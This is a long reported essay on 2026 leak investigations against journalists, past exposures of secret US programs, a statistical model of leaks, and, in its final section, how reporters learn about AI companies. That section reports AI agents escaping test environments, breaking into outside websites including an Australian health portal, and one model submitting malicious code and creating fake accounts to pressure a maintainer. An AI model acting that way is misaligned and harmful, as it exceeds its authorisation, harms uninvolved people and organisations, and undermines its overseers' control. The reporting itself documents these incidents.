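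Agents told Natanson that she was not the target. They had already arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, the contractor accused of leaking secrets to her, and Bondi said that day that the leaker was "behind bars". Since the agents had already identified their suspect, they were looking for more evidence against him, but the devices they seized also held records of her dealings with everyone else. Natanson had worked with more than 1,200 confidential sources in the previous year, according to the Tampa Free Press' *Federal Court Blocks FBI From Reviewing Seized Materials Of Washington Post Reporter* (2026).

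The Post went to court a week later, and the same day Magistrate Judge William Porter ordered the government not to look at the material until he decided what to do with it. He had approved the warrant, but prosecutors had not mentioned the Privacy Protection Act in their application. Porter wrote that the omission had "seriously undermined" his confidence in what the government told him, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). Another journalist, Tim Burke, has sued over a similar omission in a secret search of his Google and Twitter accounts, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ's secret search of journalist's accounts omitted press law*.

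The Justice Department wanted a filter team, made up of government employees not working on the case, to search Natanson's devices and pass on only what the warrant covered. On February 24 Porter rejected the idea, comparing it to putting the "government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse", and decided that the court would do the search. The government had conceded that it had probable cause for only a small fraction of what it had taken. Porter ordered it to return the rest of the information but refused to make it return the devices.

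The government appealed to District Judge Anthony Trenga, who ruled for Natanson and the Post on May 4. Trenga held that the Privacy Protection Act barred the government from searching the protected material "in this particular case". He accepted that national security was a compelling interest but wrote that the government could not "unilaterally sacrifice constitutional rights" for it.

Natanson's other sources gained the most from the rulings, since investigators may never see their names, but prosecutors can still receive anything the court finds within the warrant. Natanson lost her working tools and her notes, and the rulings could not undo that. The government had suggested that she buy a new phone and laptop and start again, a suggestion Porter called "unjust and unreasonable".

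### Subpoenas to three newspapers

In June the Associated Press reported that the Justice Department had subpoenaed reporters at The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal to testify to a grand jury, then withdrawn the subpoenas. One was for Ellen Nakashima of the Post, who had written about the war with Iran and American strikes on boats in the Caribbean. In *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*, Durkin Richer and Tucker (2026) could not establish why the department withdrew the subpoenas or which stories it was investigating. The newspapers had challenged the subpoenas in court, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ backtracks on exceedingly rare move against journalists* (2026), so prosecutors may have expected to lose.

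The next, more public dispute began in early July, when The New York Times reported that security concerns had kept Trump from flying home from a summit in Turkey on the new Air Force One, a jet that Qatar had given him. On July 10, two days after the first article, prosecutors subpoenaed Times reporters to testify. Armed FBI agents went to the home of one of them, Julian Barnes, while he was there with his family. Prosecutors then sought phone records.

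At a hearing in Manhattan on July 23, Judge Arun Subramanian repeatedly asked how subpoenas could be a last resort two days after publication, according to NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026). Sean Buckley, representing the government, answered that they had been a last resort given what prosecutors knew at the time. He also argued that the attorney general's approval could override the protections for journalists.

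Other mistakes came out at the hearing. Prosecutors had subpoenaed the phone records of one reporter's mother and two reporters' spouses, apparently because a database had linked the numbers to the reporters. They had also asked another judge to bar phone companies from telling the journalists about the demand, arguing that doing so would reveal the investigation, which the department had publicly confirmed days earlier.

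Subramanian said he would cancel the subpoenas if the government did not withdraw them, and he threatened to penalize its lawyers. The government withdrew them that afternoon. A department spokesperson complained that the judge was keeping "core evidence" from a grand jury and said the investigation would continue.

The judge relied partly on the department's own rules but also on a 2006 decision by the federal appeals court for New York, which does bind prosecutors there. That court held that whatever protection reporters have for their sources extends to their phone records, but it let prosecutors get the records of two Times reporters because it thought they had a strong need and no other way to get the information. Twenty years later, prosecutors couldn't meet that standard because they had barely begun to look elsewhere.

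### Matthew Cole and the LinkedIn order

Matthew Cole, a freelance reporter, is fighting a subpoena in a much less favorable court. In September 2025 he and Dave Philipps reported in The New York Times that a Navy SEAL team had tried to plant a listening device on the North Korean coast in 2019 and killed several unarmed North Koreans who came across the operation. In February 2026 prosecutors in Newport News, Virginia, subpoenaed Cole for testimony and two years of notes, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation* (2026). The public didn't learn of the subpoena until August 1.

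By then a magistrate judge, Douglas Miller, had recommended that the court reject Cole's challenge. Cole objected, and a district judge heard the dispute on November 19. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court should quash subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer* (2026) argues that the subpoena is far too broad because it would force Cole to identify two dozen sources. The committee also argues that the Espionage Act is unconstitutionally vague when prosecutors use it against journalists' sources. That argument could help many people if it succeeded, but a trial judge in Virginia is unlikely to accept it because the Fourth Circuit upheld Samuel Morison's conviction under the act in 1988.

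Cole was still fighting the subpoena in late November. If he loses and still refuses to testify, he could face fines or jail. A ruling in his favor could protect what is in his notes and memory, but investigators may already know whom he called, because the government has secretly obtained his phone records, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist's sources*.

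Nine days before Cole's hearing, the Fourth Circuit decided a case that may concern the same story. A Virginia judge, Elizabeth Hanes, had ordered LinkedIn to hand over records of a group of journalists' private messages. According to *Reagan judge delivers stinging rebuke over Trump DOJ's secret records grab* (Yemi, 2026), prosecutors wanted to know whom the journalists had messaged over 18 months but did not ask for the contents. Hanes also barred LinkedIn from telling the journalists about the demand. Since they could not object themselves, LinkedIn objected on their behalf.

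The appeals court sided mostly with the company. The journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories in that period, and the order would have exposed every confidential source they had messaged on LinkedIn. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who had voted to uphold Morison's conviction in 1988, wrote for a unanimous court that the order was "substantially overbroad". But the judges refused to cancel it and told Hanes to narrow it instead, according to Kunzelman's Associated Press report, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* (2026). Wilkinson thought the law could protect both security and free speech.

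The president of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called the ruling "a big deal" in the group's *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026) and predicted that lawyers would quote it for a long time. He is probably right, because appeals courts rarely say so much in favor of confidential sources. The ruling may also help Cole, whose subpoena covers an even longer period. But it did not overturn the Risen decision, and a narrower order could still identify the person who told the journalists about the military operation, which is what prosecutors wanted.

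### Catherine Herridge's petition

Private citizens can also try to force reporters to name sources. In 2017 Catherine Herridge, then at Fox News, reported on an FBI investigation into whether Yanping Chen, a scientist who ran an online university in Virginia, had hidden past service in the Chinese military. Prosecutors never charged Chen. She sued the FBI and the Justice Department under the Privacy Act, which lets people seek compensation when the government mishandles information about them. In 2022 she subpoenaed Herridge to find out who had leaked the information about her.

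Herridge refused to answer, and a judge fined her $800 a day. After she paid $14,400, another ruling in August 2026 suspended the fine and returned the money while she asked the Supreme Court to hear her case. Stern (2026) wrote in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that the Court could decide as early as December whether to take the case. If the Court declines, the fines will resume, and the judge could eventually send Herridge to jail.

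Stern, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, argues that no individual's compensation is worth weakening reporters' promises to their sources, especially as Chen might win as little as $1,000. But Chen has a real grievance, because the government investigated her, never charged her, and apparently let someone give private information about her to a television network. Without the source's name, she may be unable to prove her case.

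The decision was still pending when City Journal published *Catherine Herridge and What's at Stake for Investigative Journalism* on December 2. Judith Miller, who wrote the article, spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to name a source while she was a reporter at the Times. The Justice Department's rules would not help Herridge even if a court could enforce them, because they apply to the department, not to private litigants. If the Supreme Court hears the case, it could say more about reporter's privilege than it has since *Branzburg*, though a ruling about civil lawsuits might not affect grand jury cases.

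### What the courts stopped

Courts in 2026 mainly protected sources whom prosecutors were not looking for. Porter and Trenga kept the FBI from going through the names of Natanson's other contacts, and the Fourth Circuit gave similar protection to the people who had messaged the LinkedIn journalists. No court held that the Constitution lets a reporter protect the source of a classified leak from a careful, narrow demand. Prosecutors who first fully searched the government's own records and then asked for two weeks of one reporter's call records would avoid most of the objections judges raised.

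Judges also did little to ensure that reporters could object before investigators obtained their material. The FBI already had Natanson's devices when the Post went to court, and prosecutors had Cole's phone records before he could object. Prosecutors withdrew the Post, Journal and Times subpoenas, which spared the reporters but left no appeals court decision that other reporters could use.

Much may depend on where prosecutors convene a grand jury. Cole lives in New York, where the Times reporters had a helpful precedent, but prosecutors subpoenaed him in Virginia, where the Risen decision applies. They had an ordinary reason to be there, since Virginia has many military bases and the leaked information may well have come from the state, but the Risen decision would also have given them a strong reason to prefer it.

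### Do sources fall silent?

Journalists say that exposing one source frightens many others. This is plausible but hard to measure. Nobody can count the people who decided against calling a reporter, so the best studies have asked reporters instead.

In 1972 the Supreme Court had a survey of 975 reporters by Vincent Blasi, a law professor. Slightly more than half said they relied on regular confidential sources for at least a tenth of their stories. Of that group, only 8 percent could say with some certainty that the threat of subpoenas had harmed their work, and another 11 percent weren't sure. Justice White cited the figures as a reason to doubt that his ruling would do much damage. But the survey asked about subpoenas at a time when investigators could not easily get a record of everyone a reporter had written to.

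After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the Pew Research Center did a larger study of digital surveillance, an online survey of 671 members of the professional association Investigative Reporters and Editors in December 2014. About two-thirds thought the government had probably collected data about their calls, emails or other online communications. Only 14 percent said such worries had kept them from pursuing a story or contacting a source in the past year, or had made them consider leaving investigative journalism. The respondents were not a random sample of journalists, and many did not cover national security.

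Reporters who cover national security describe a bigger effect. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union interviewed 46 journalists for a 2014 report, most of them specialists in intelligence, national security or law enforcement. Many said that officials had become more reluctant to talk, even about unclassified matters, and that stories took longer to report. Interviews can help explain how sources become frightened, but not how often. Both organizations were also campaigning against the surveillance they studied.

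These results are compatible because most reporters rarely depend on someone who risks prison. A survey of the whole profession would show a small effect even if national security sources had become much more cautious. None of the studies covers the period since the search of Natanson's home, but some officials still talk, since the Times got its Air Force One story six months after that search. Reporters can manage if most of a large agency's thousands of potential sources stay quiet, but the same level of fear might leave nobody willing to talk in a compartment of thirty people.

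## How reporters have uncovered secret programs before

Reporters have exposed secret programs even when the government let only approved people know about them. Four of the best-known American cases became public between 1975 and 2013, and each program had been running for more than three years when it was exposed.

| Program | Began | Reported | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA salvage of a Soviet submarine | July 1969 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
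| CIA secret prisons | March 2002 | November 2005 | 3 years 8 months |
| NSA warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 years 2 months |
| NSA bulk phone records | October 2001 | May 2006, from unnamed sources | 4 years 7 months |
| | | June 2013, with a document | 11 years 8 months |

Officials asked editors to hold back all or part of the story in each case, and the editors often agreed.

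### The Glomar Explorer

A Soviet submarine sank in the Pacific in March 1968, and the next year the CIA set up a team to raise it from a depth of more than three miles. The agency could not hide the enormous ship it needed, so the billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name to a cover story that the ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, was going to mine the seabed. In the summer of 1974 the crew got hold of the submarine, but most of it broke off and sank again.

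Seymour Hersh of *The New York Times* had already heard about the project when CIA Director William Colby asked him in early 1974 not to pursue it, and he agreed. That June, burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles. The CIA feared they had taken a memo about the ship, and police learned of the project during the search for the memo. On February 7, 1975, the *Los Angeles Times* published a story based on talk among local police, but it wrongly placed the submarine in the Atlantic.

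Colby persuaded that paper and several other news organizations to print nothing more. The agreement lasted until March 18, when the columnist Jack Anderson told the story on the radio. The Times ran Hersh's account the next day. As with the wartime press code, each editor had an incentive to wait only as long as the others did.

The CIA continued to hide what it had recovered. When a journalist, Harriet Phillippi, requested records of Colby's campaign to silence the press, the agency refused to say whether any existed. Lawyers still call this kind of refusal a "Glomar response". In 2010 the CIA released a history of the operation with many details of the recovery blacked out.

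### The CIA's secret prisons

President George W. Bush authorized the CIA to detain terrorism suspects in September 2001, and the agency opened its first secret prison, in Thailand, the following March. Dana Priest of The Washington Post revealed the prison network on November 2, 2005, citing American and foreign officials. Senior US officials asked the Post not to name the Eastern European countries involved, and it agreed. Human Rights Watch named Poland and Romania within days, relying partly on flight records.

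Reporters had already learned a lot by tracking the CIA's planes. Hobbyists photograph aircraft at airports and post the registration numbers online. In 2004 a Swedish television program identified a jet that had taken two prisoners from Stockholm to Egypt. The jet was registered to a Massachusetts company whose officers seemed to exist only on paper. Reporters could then look up where the company's planes had landed. Flight records did not show who was on board or what happened to them, so reporters still needed people to explain the flights.

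The Times could have revealed the Thai prison three years before the Post did. Its reporter James Risen asked the CIA about the prison in late 2002, but the administration persuaded his editors to drop the story, as he recounts in The Intercept's *The Biggest Secret* (2018). A Senate report later found that the CIA decided to close the prison partly because the newspaper knew about it. The CIA then moved the prisoners to another country.

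A week after the Post's story, a senior CIA official had videotapes of interrogations destroyed. The public did not learn of this until 2007. The Senate report, published in part in 2014, counted at least 119 prisoners and still concealed the names of the host countries.

### The wiretapping story the Times held for a year

In October 2001 Bush secretly allowed the NSA to intercept Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the agency to get warrants from a special court.

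In the spring of 2004, a nervous source told Risen that something very big and very secret was going on, but would not say what. Risen kept going back, and late that summer, as Risen was leaving the source's home, the source described the program in about ten minutes. A second source confirmed it in a quiet bar and explained how the NSA tapped the switches that carry calls and emails into and out of the country.

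Eric Lichtblau, who sat next to Risen and covered the Justice Department, was hearing that officials there might be ignoring the law on wiretaps. One of his sources was Thomas Tamm, a department lawyer who later identified himself publicly. Tamm had no clearance for the program, but he had noticed that his office handled some warrant requests unusually.

That fall Risen bluffed his way into a phone call with Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, and read him the opening of a draft. Hayden gasped, then said that whatever the agency was doing was legal and effective. Within days he asked Philip Taubman, the paper's Washington bureau chief, not to publish.

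Bill Keller, the executive editor, first rejected the story a week or two before the 2004 presidential election. Risen warned him that a key source might take it elsewhere, which made Keller suspect the source of a political motive. Keller did not want the election to affect his decision, but Risen replied that holding the story could also affect the election.

The reporters tried again after Bush won. James Comey, then deputy attorney general, told them he had some qualms about the program but said it was too important to reveal. He didn't mention that he and other senior officials had nearly resigned over it that March. Hayden invited Taubman, without the reporters, to meet the people who ran the program, and Taubman promised not to share the technical details. Representative Jane Harman, one of the few members of Congress who knew about the program, also urged him not to publish. In mid-December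 Taubman rejected the story.

Lichtblau's editors then assigned him to cover the debate in Congress over renewing the Patriot Act, a law on surveillance powers. He told WNYC Studios that the secret "really went to the heart of what was being debated so publicly by Congress". Most members in the debate did not know the president had already bypassed the law.

Risen took leave to write a book, *State of War*, and put the story in it. When Taubman found out in 2005, he accused Risen of insubordination. Managing editor Jill Abramson told Keller that the editors would "look like idiots" if they were still holding the story when the book appeared. The editors let the reporters resume work on condition that Risen would remove the chapter if the paper again decided against publishing. Risen agreed but did not intend to remove it.

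The new reporting undermined officials' false assurance to Keller and Taubman that the NSA collected only records of calls and emails and did not listen to the calls or read the emails without a warrant. Lichtblau also learned that some officials feared prosecution for their part in the program. Keller told Risen that he began to change his mind when he realized the administration had been disingenuous.

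In early December, Bush called Keller and the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, to the Oval Office and told Sulzberger he would have blood on his hands if the paper went ahead. Days later, a source told Lichtblau that the White House had considered asking a judge to stop the story. The Times quickly put the story online, which left little time for a court order, and printed it on December 16, 2005. The article disclosed the delay, but the paper would not explain it further, even to its public editor.

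Most of these details come from Risen, who had a personal stake in the dispute but also published the editors' side. Keller still defended both his decisions, saying that the country was traumatized in 2004 and that an editor must take officials seriously when they say lives are at risk. Taubman said he would have decided differently if he had known how much more surveillance there was.

The extra year improved the article, because the reporters learned about the legal doubts and the false assurances. But the editors had also kept Lichtblau off the story for months, and the book forced them to return to it. Most troubling, Taubman and Keller relied on secret briefings that they could not check with the reporters who knew the subject best. The Times also lost a later story, because the delay led Edward Snowden to take his documents elsewhere.

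### Phone records in 2006 and 2013

The article revealed only part of what Bush had authorized. On May 11, 2006, *USA Today* reported that the NSA was building a database of Americans' phone calls using records from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. It cited people with direct knowledge of the arrangement but published no document. Verizon and BellSouth denied the report, and in June the paper said it could not confirm that those two companies had contracted to supply the records. The NSA continued to collect Americans' phone records after the report.

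Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, had documents describing a room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. He took them to the *Los Angeles Times*, whose editor, Dean Baquet, discussed the story with intelligence chiefs and decided not to run it. Baquet said government pressure played no part in his decision. Other news organizations published Klein's account in 2006.

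At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so without revealing a secret.

On June 5 *The Guardian* published a court order from Snowden's documents that required a Verizon company to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. Officials had asked the paper's American editor, Janine Gibson, for more time, but she published that evening. Clapper acknowledged the program the next day. *USA Today* had described much the same program seven years earlier, but the government could not easily deny or ignore a signed court order.

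### Why these programs came out

The government had cleared some 3,000 people for the wiretapping program by January 2007. That gave reporters many people to approach, but almost all of them kept quiet. The dispute over whether the program was legal probably helped reporters more. It gave people who thought the program was illegal a reason to take the risk, and it spread knowledge of the program among lawyers. In late 2005, with colleagues present, one official loudly denied knowing anything about the program, then whispered to Risen, "Check out when Ashcroft was sick." The clue led to the hospital room where White House aides had tried to get the ailing attorney general, John Ashcroft, to overrule Comey.

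Using outside companies also made programs harder to hide. The salvage operation depended on Hughes's business, and the NSA depended on phone companies. Snowden worked for a contractor. Companies have their own employees, offices and files, so an agency may not know who could find out about a program. But companies can also refuse to help reporters. When Risen asked AT&T about its network in 2004, a friendly spokesperson offered to arrange interviews and perhaps a tour, then stopped returning his calls.

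Reporters could also learn about the prisons from foreign officials, who had made no promise of secrecy to Washington. European journalists, prosecutors and investigators could pursue the matter under their own laws. The wiretapping program left few traces that an outsider could photograph, so reporting on it depended much more on sources inside the government.

### Reporters' access to the Pentagon

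Reporters often meet future sources through ordinary contact with officials, and this has become much harder at the Pentagon. For decades, accredited journalists could keep desks in the building and walk through many of its corridors without an escort. They could question an official after a briefing or run into the country's top general at Starbucks.

In October 2025 the Defense Department said it could treat reporters as security risks and take away their passes if they solicited information it had not approved for release, including some unclassified information. A social media post asking Pentagon employees for tips could count as solicitation. Most accredited journalists, including those from Fox News, refused to sign an acknowledgment of the policy and handed in their passes, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *The New York Times Company v. Department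 of Defense* (2026). *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026) reports that only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association signed. The department gave passes to new outlets, many of which openly supported the administration.

The Times sued, and the courts have gone back and forth since:

- **March 20, 2026.** Judge Paul Friedman struck down the disputed rules. He found them too vague and concluded that their real purpose was to "weed out disfavored journalists".
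- **March 23.** The department closed the reporters' workspace. It also barred them from the building except for press conferences and arranged interviews, and required an escort at all times.
- **April 9.** Friedman blocked the escort rule, among others. On April 27 an appeals panel let the department enforce it during the appeal, because his first order had not dealt with escorts.
- **June 30.** Friedman blocked the escort rule again, in a new lawsuit.
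- **July 16.** The appeals court reinstated it while it considered the case. The judges divided 2–1, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026). The majority thought that a rule applying to all journalists was probably too mild to count as illegal retaliation.

Officials are unlikely to say anything risky to a reporter when a government escort is present. The escort rule will probably do the most harm to everyday coverage of the military, which depends on quick questions and chance meetings. It may matter less for coverage of the most secret programs. The CIA has no press room and does not let reporters walk its halls, and Risen found his sources there by listening patiently to people for years. But a reporter who never meets anyone at the Pentagon will have fewer people to call when a secret program goes wrong.

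### Grimes's model of leaks

Four cases cannot show how likely a typical secret is to come out. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (*PLOS ONE*, 2016), Grimes tried to calculate this with a simple model. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have involved too many people to stay secret.

The model gives every insider the same small chance, *p*, of exposing the secret in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. If there are *N* insiders, the chance that none of them does so that year is (1 − p)^N. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one does, which Grimes uses as the yearly rate of exposure. Over *t* years, the chance of exposure is then:

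1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that had come out, assuming that by then the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. The lowest estimate came from PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance program that Snowden revealed. With 30,000 insiders and six years, *p* comes to 0.00000409, or about four in a million. The highest, 0.000245, came from faulty forensic work at the FBI, with 500 insiders and six years. The results for a five-year secret depend heavily on which estimate one uses:

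| Insiders | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.000245 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 97% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 99% |

The original paper also covered groups whose membership changes, but some of its curves for these groups wrongly showed the chance of past exposure falling as insiders died, although exposure cannot be undone. On the journal's website, mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016), in *Reader Comments*, discussed flaws in the equations, and one commenter called the input values "completely unsupportable". Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula by adding up the risk over time. The correction does not affect the version above, which assumes a constant number of insiders.

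The data are a bigger problem. Grimes used only secrets that came out, because nobody has a list of those that never did. He acknowledges that this could make *p* too high. He also counted the entire NSA staff as PRISM insiders, which lowers *p*. If only 1,000 of them had known, the estimate would be thirty times higher. He deliberately chose a low figure so that his case against hoaxes would hold even if people were very good at keeping secrets, so it is a poor choice for predicting when a real program will leak.

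Another limitation is that the model accounts for compartments only through a smaller *N*. If *N* included all 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the model would give a 70 percent chance of exposure within three years, but most of them didn't know they were building a bomb. The model also assumes that insiders act independently, each with a fixed chance of leaking, when a well-publicized prosecution can frighten all of them at once and a dispute over legality can make several of them ready to talk.

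Under the model, with 3,000 insiders and the low value of *p*, the wiretapping program had about a 5 percent chance of coming out by December 2005. One unlikely event doesn't disprove the model, but the model leaves out the lawyers' revolt that helped expose the program. It also assumes that any leak exposes the secret, yet Hersh and Risen each had their story more than a year before the Times printed it.

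### What the disclosures cost and changed

The salvage case offers the clearest evidence that reporting disrupted an intelligence operation. The CIA had hoped to return for the rest of the submarine in the summer of 1975, but it abandoned the plan after the story came out and a Soviet ship began watching the site. Nobody outside the government can judge how much intelligence the CIA lost. Anderson said Navy experts had told him that the submarine held no real secrets.

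The Senate report found that after the Post's article, one host country demanded that the CIA close its prison there almost immediately. Officials had correctly warned that publicity would damage cooperation with foreign governments. Whether this harmed the United States depends on whether the prisons were worth having, and the report concluded that the brutal interrogations in them were not an effective way to get intelligence.

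Bush called the wiretapping leak a "shameful act", and officials described the program as the crown jewel of counterterrorism. However, when the FBI examined a sample of the tips it had received from the NSA's program between 2001 and 2004, it found that only 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution to identifying terrorists, deporting suspects or recruiting informants. It also found that none of the wiretapping leads from August 2004 to January 2006 had been useful. These figures don't measure the damage from revealing the program, but they make the claim that publication would lead to deaths harder to believe.

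Hayden later insisted that what the newspapers revealed in December 2005 had been "consistently deemed lawful by the Justice Department" (quoted in Shorenstein Center, 2012). His careful wording left out another part of the program, the bulk collection of internet records, which the Times had not described. The department's revolt in 2004 was mainly about that collection.

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said surveillance had helped stop 54 terrorist plots. He later conceded the phone records had mattered in only one or two cases. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. But Snowden took far more than the phone records order. A heavily redacted Defense Intelligence Agency report called the amount of compromised knowledge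 "staggering", and the public evidence on the phone program does not show how much harm the rest of the material did.

The reforms were uneven, and most took years. George W. Bush acknowledged the CIA's secret prisons in September 2006 and moved fourteen prisoners to Guantánamo Bay. Barack Obama ordered the CIA to close its detention sites in 2009, and in 2015 Congress limited interrogators across the government to the methods in the Army's interrogation manual.

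The surveillance court began supervising the wiretapping program in January 2007. In 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed much of what Bush had done in secret and protected the phone companies from lawsuits over their help. But in 2015, two years after the court order was published, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and left the records with the phone companies.

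## Where reporting on AI companies gets its information

Reporters who cover AI companies have more ways to get information than those who investigated the CIA's prisons or the NSA's wiretapping. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep many secrets, but most are business secrets rather than classified ones. An employee who gives one to a reporter may be fired or sued, whereas someone with a clearance who leaks classified information can go to prison. AI companies also publish reports on their own models, let some outsiders test them, and have to produce documents when someone sues. Even so, most of the detailed information originates inside the companies, which often decide when to release it.

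### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for life and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

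The agreements help explain why former staff had said so little publicly. At least seven safety researchers had left since the previous November, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which summarized Vox's reporting.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Four days later Vox published company documents that contained such terms, some signed by senior executives, including Altman. His signature made his answer much harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not enforce the promises or cancel their equity.

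On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to:

- Stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics by withholding money they have earned.
- Create an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
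- Let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The final request mattered most to reporters because it would have let an employee release secrets, though only as a last resort. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them.

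Some pressure to stay quiet remained after the agreements ended. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

### Staff and leaked documents

Reporters can learn of an event at an AI company from a single insider without always learning the reason for it. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo relied on one person with knowledge of the matter for *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. They named the two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, but could not find out what OpenAI thought the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that his alleged leak was a planning document on safety, which he had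 shared with three outside researchers for comment.

Reporters who obtain an internal document can quote the company's own words, which the company can't easily dismiss as a misunderstanding. In August 2025 Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

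Leaks can also show what companies want from lawmakers. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics could then argue about particular clauses, and Anthropic agreed that the wording on state laws was not precise enough.

### Company reports and the people affected

AI companies usually release each major model with a system card, a long document describing how they tested the model and what went wrong. Since the summer of 2026, they have also published reports on incidents in which their models broke into real computer systems. These reports contain details a reporter would struggle to get elsewhere, but they often appear long after the event.

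| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Discovered | Made public | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | August | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Three other Claude models broke into outside systems during tests | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI model broke into an Australian health statistics site | June | Mid-August | September 23 | Australia's prime minister |
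| AI agents targeted real people and organizations during a British government test | July | July 28 | August 4 | The UK AI Security Institute |

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

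OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three break-ins. The company managed to reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Nobody outside Anthropic could have told a reporter about those two break-ins, and Anthropic did not name the organizations.

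The Australian case became public differently, through an announcement by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on September 23. OpenAI had discovered in mid-August that one of its models had entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Portal, but did not notify the agency until September 10. Albanese complained that the notice was an email to a generic government inbox. OpenAI said in ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) that it had been checking the facts and what information the model had seen, and had found no evidence of access to patient records. Six days after the announcement, OpenAI apologized and acknowledged that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

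Outside researchers identified at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate without permission, according to iTnews' *OpenAI rogue agent activity wider-ranging than disclosed*. In *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, published in September, Moon (2026) credited both researchers and Albanese with revealing further incidents. An AI agent that acts on the open internet may leave evidence on computers its maker does not control, which reporters can use to check the company's account.

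Even an accurate company report may interpret the facts too kindly. On July 30 Anthropic wrote that the three break-ins by its models were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were inside a simulation. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped after realizing its target was real. On September 9 Anthropic withdrew much of this interpretation, saying that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. When it reran the newest model from points in the same episode, the model usually continued the attack.

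Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction and a full transcript of one attack that others could study. But for six weeks, reporters had little information other than the company's milder version.

### Outside evaluators

Independent testers can produce an account that the company did not write. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models for dangerous abilities. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, stated that agents had acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In a follow-up that October, AISI (2026) described the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it.

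Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as the follow-up and attributed nine of the runs to Mythos 5, which AISI had tested in 43 runs. Readers could therefore compare two investigations of the same behavior. AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The report also found similar results in other companies' models, which Anthropic's account of its own model could not have established.

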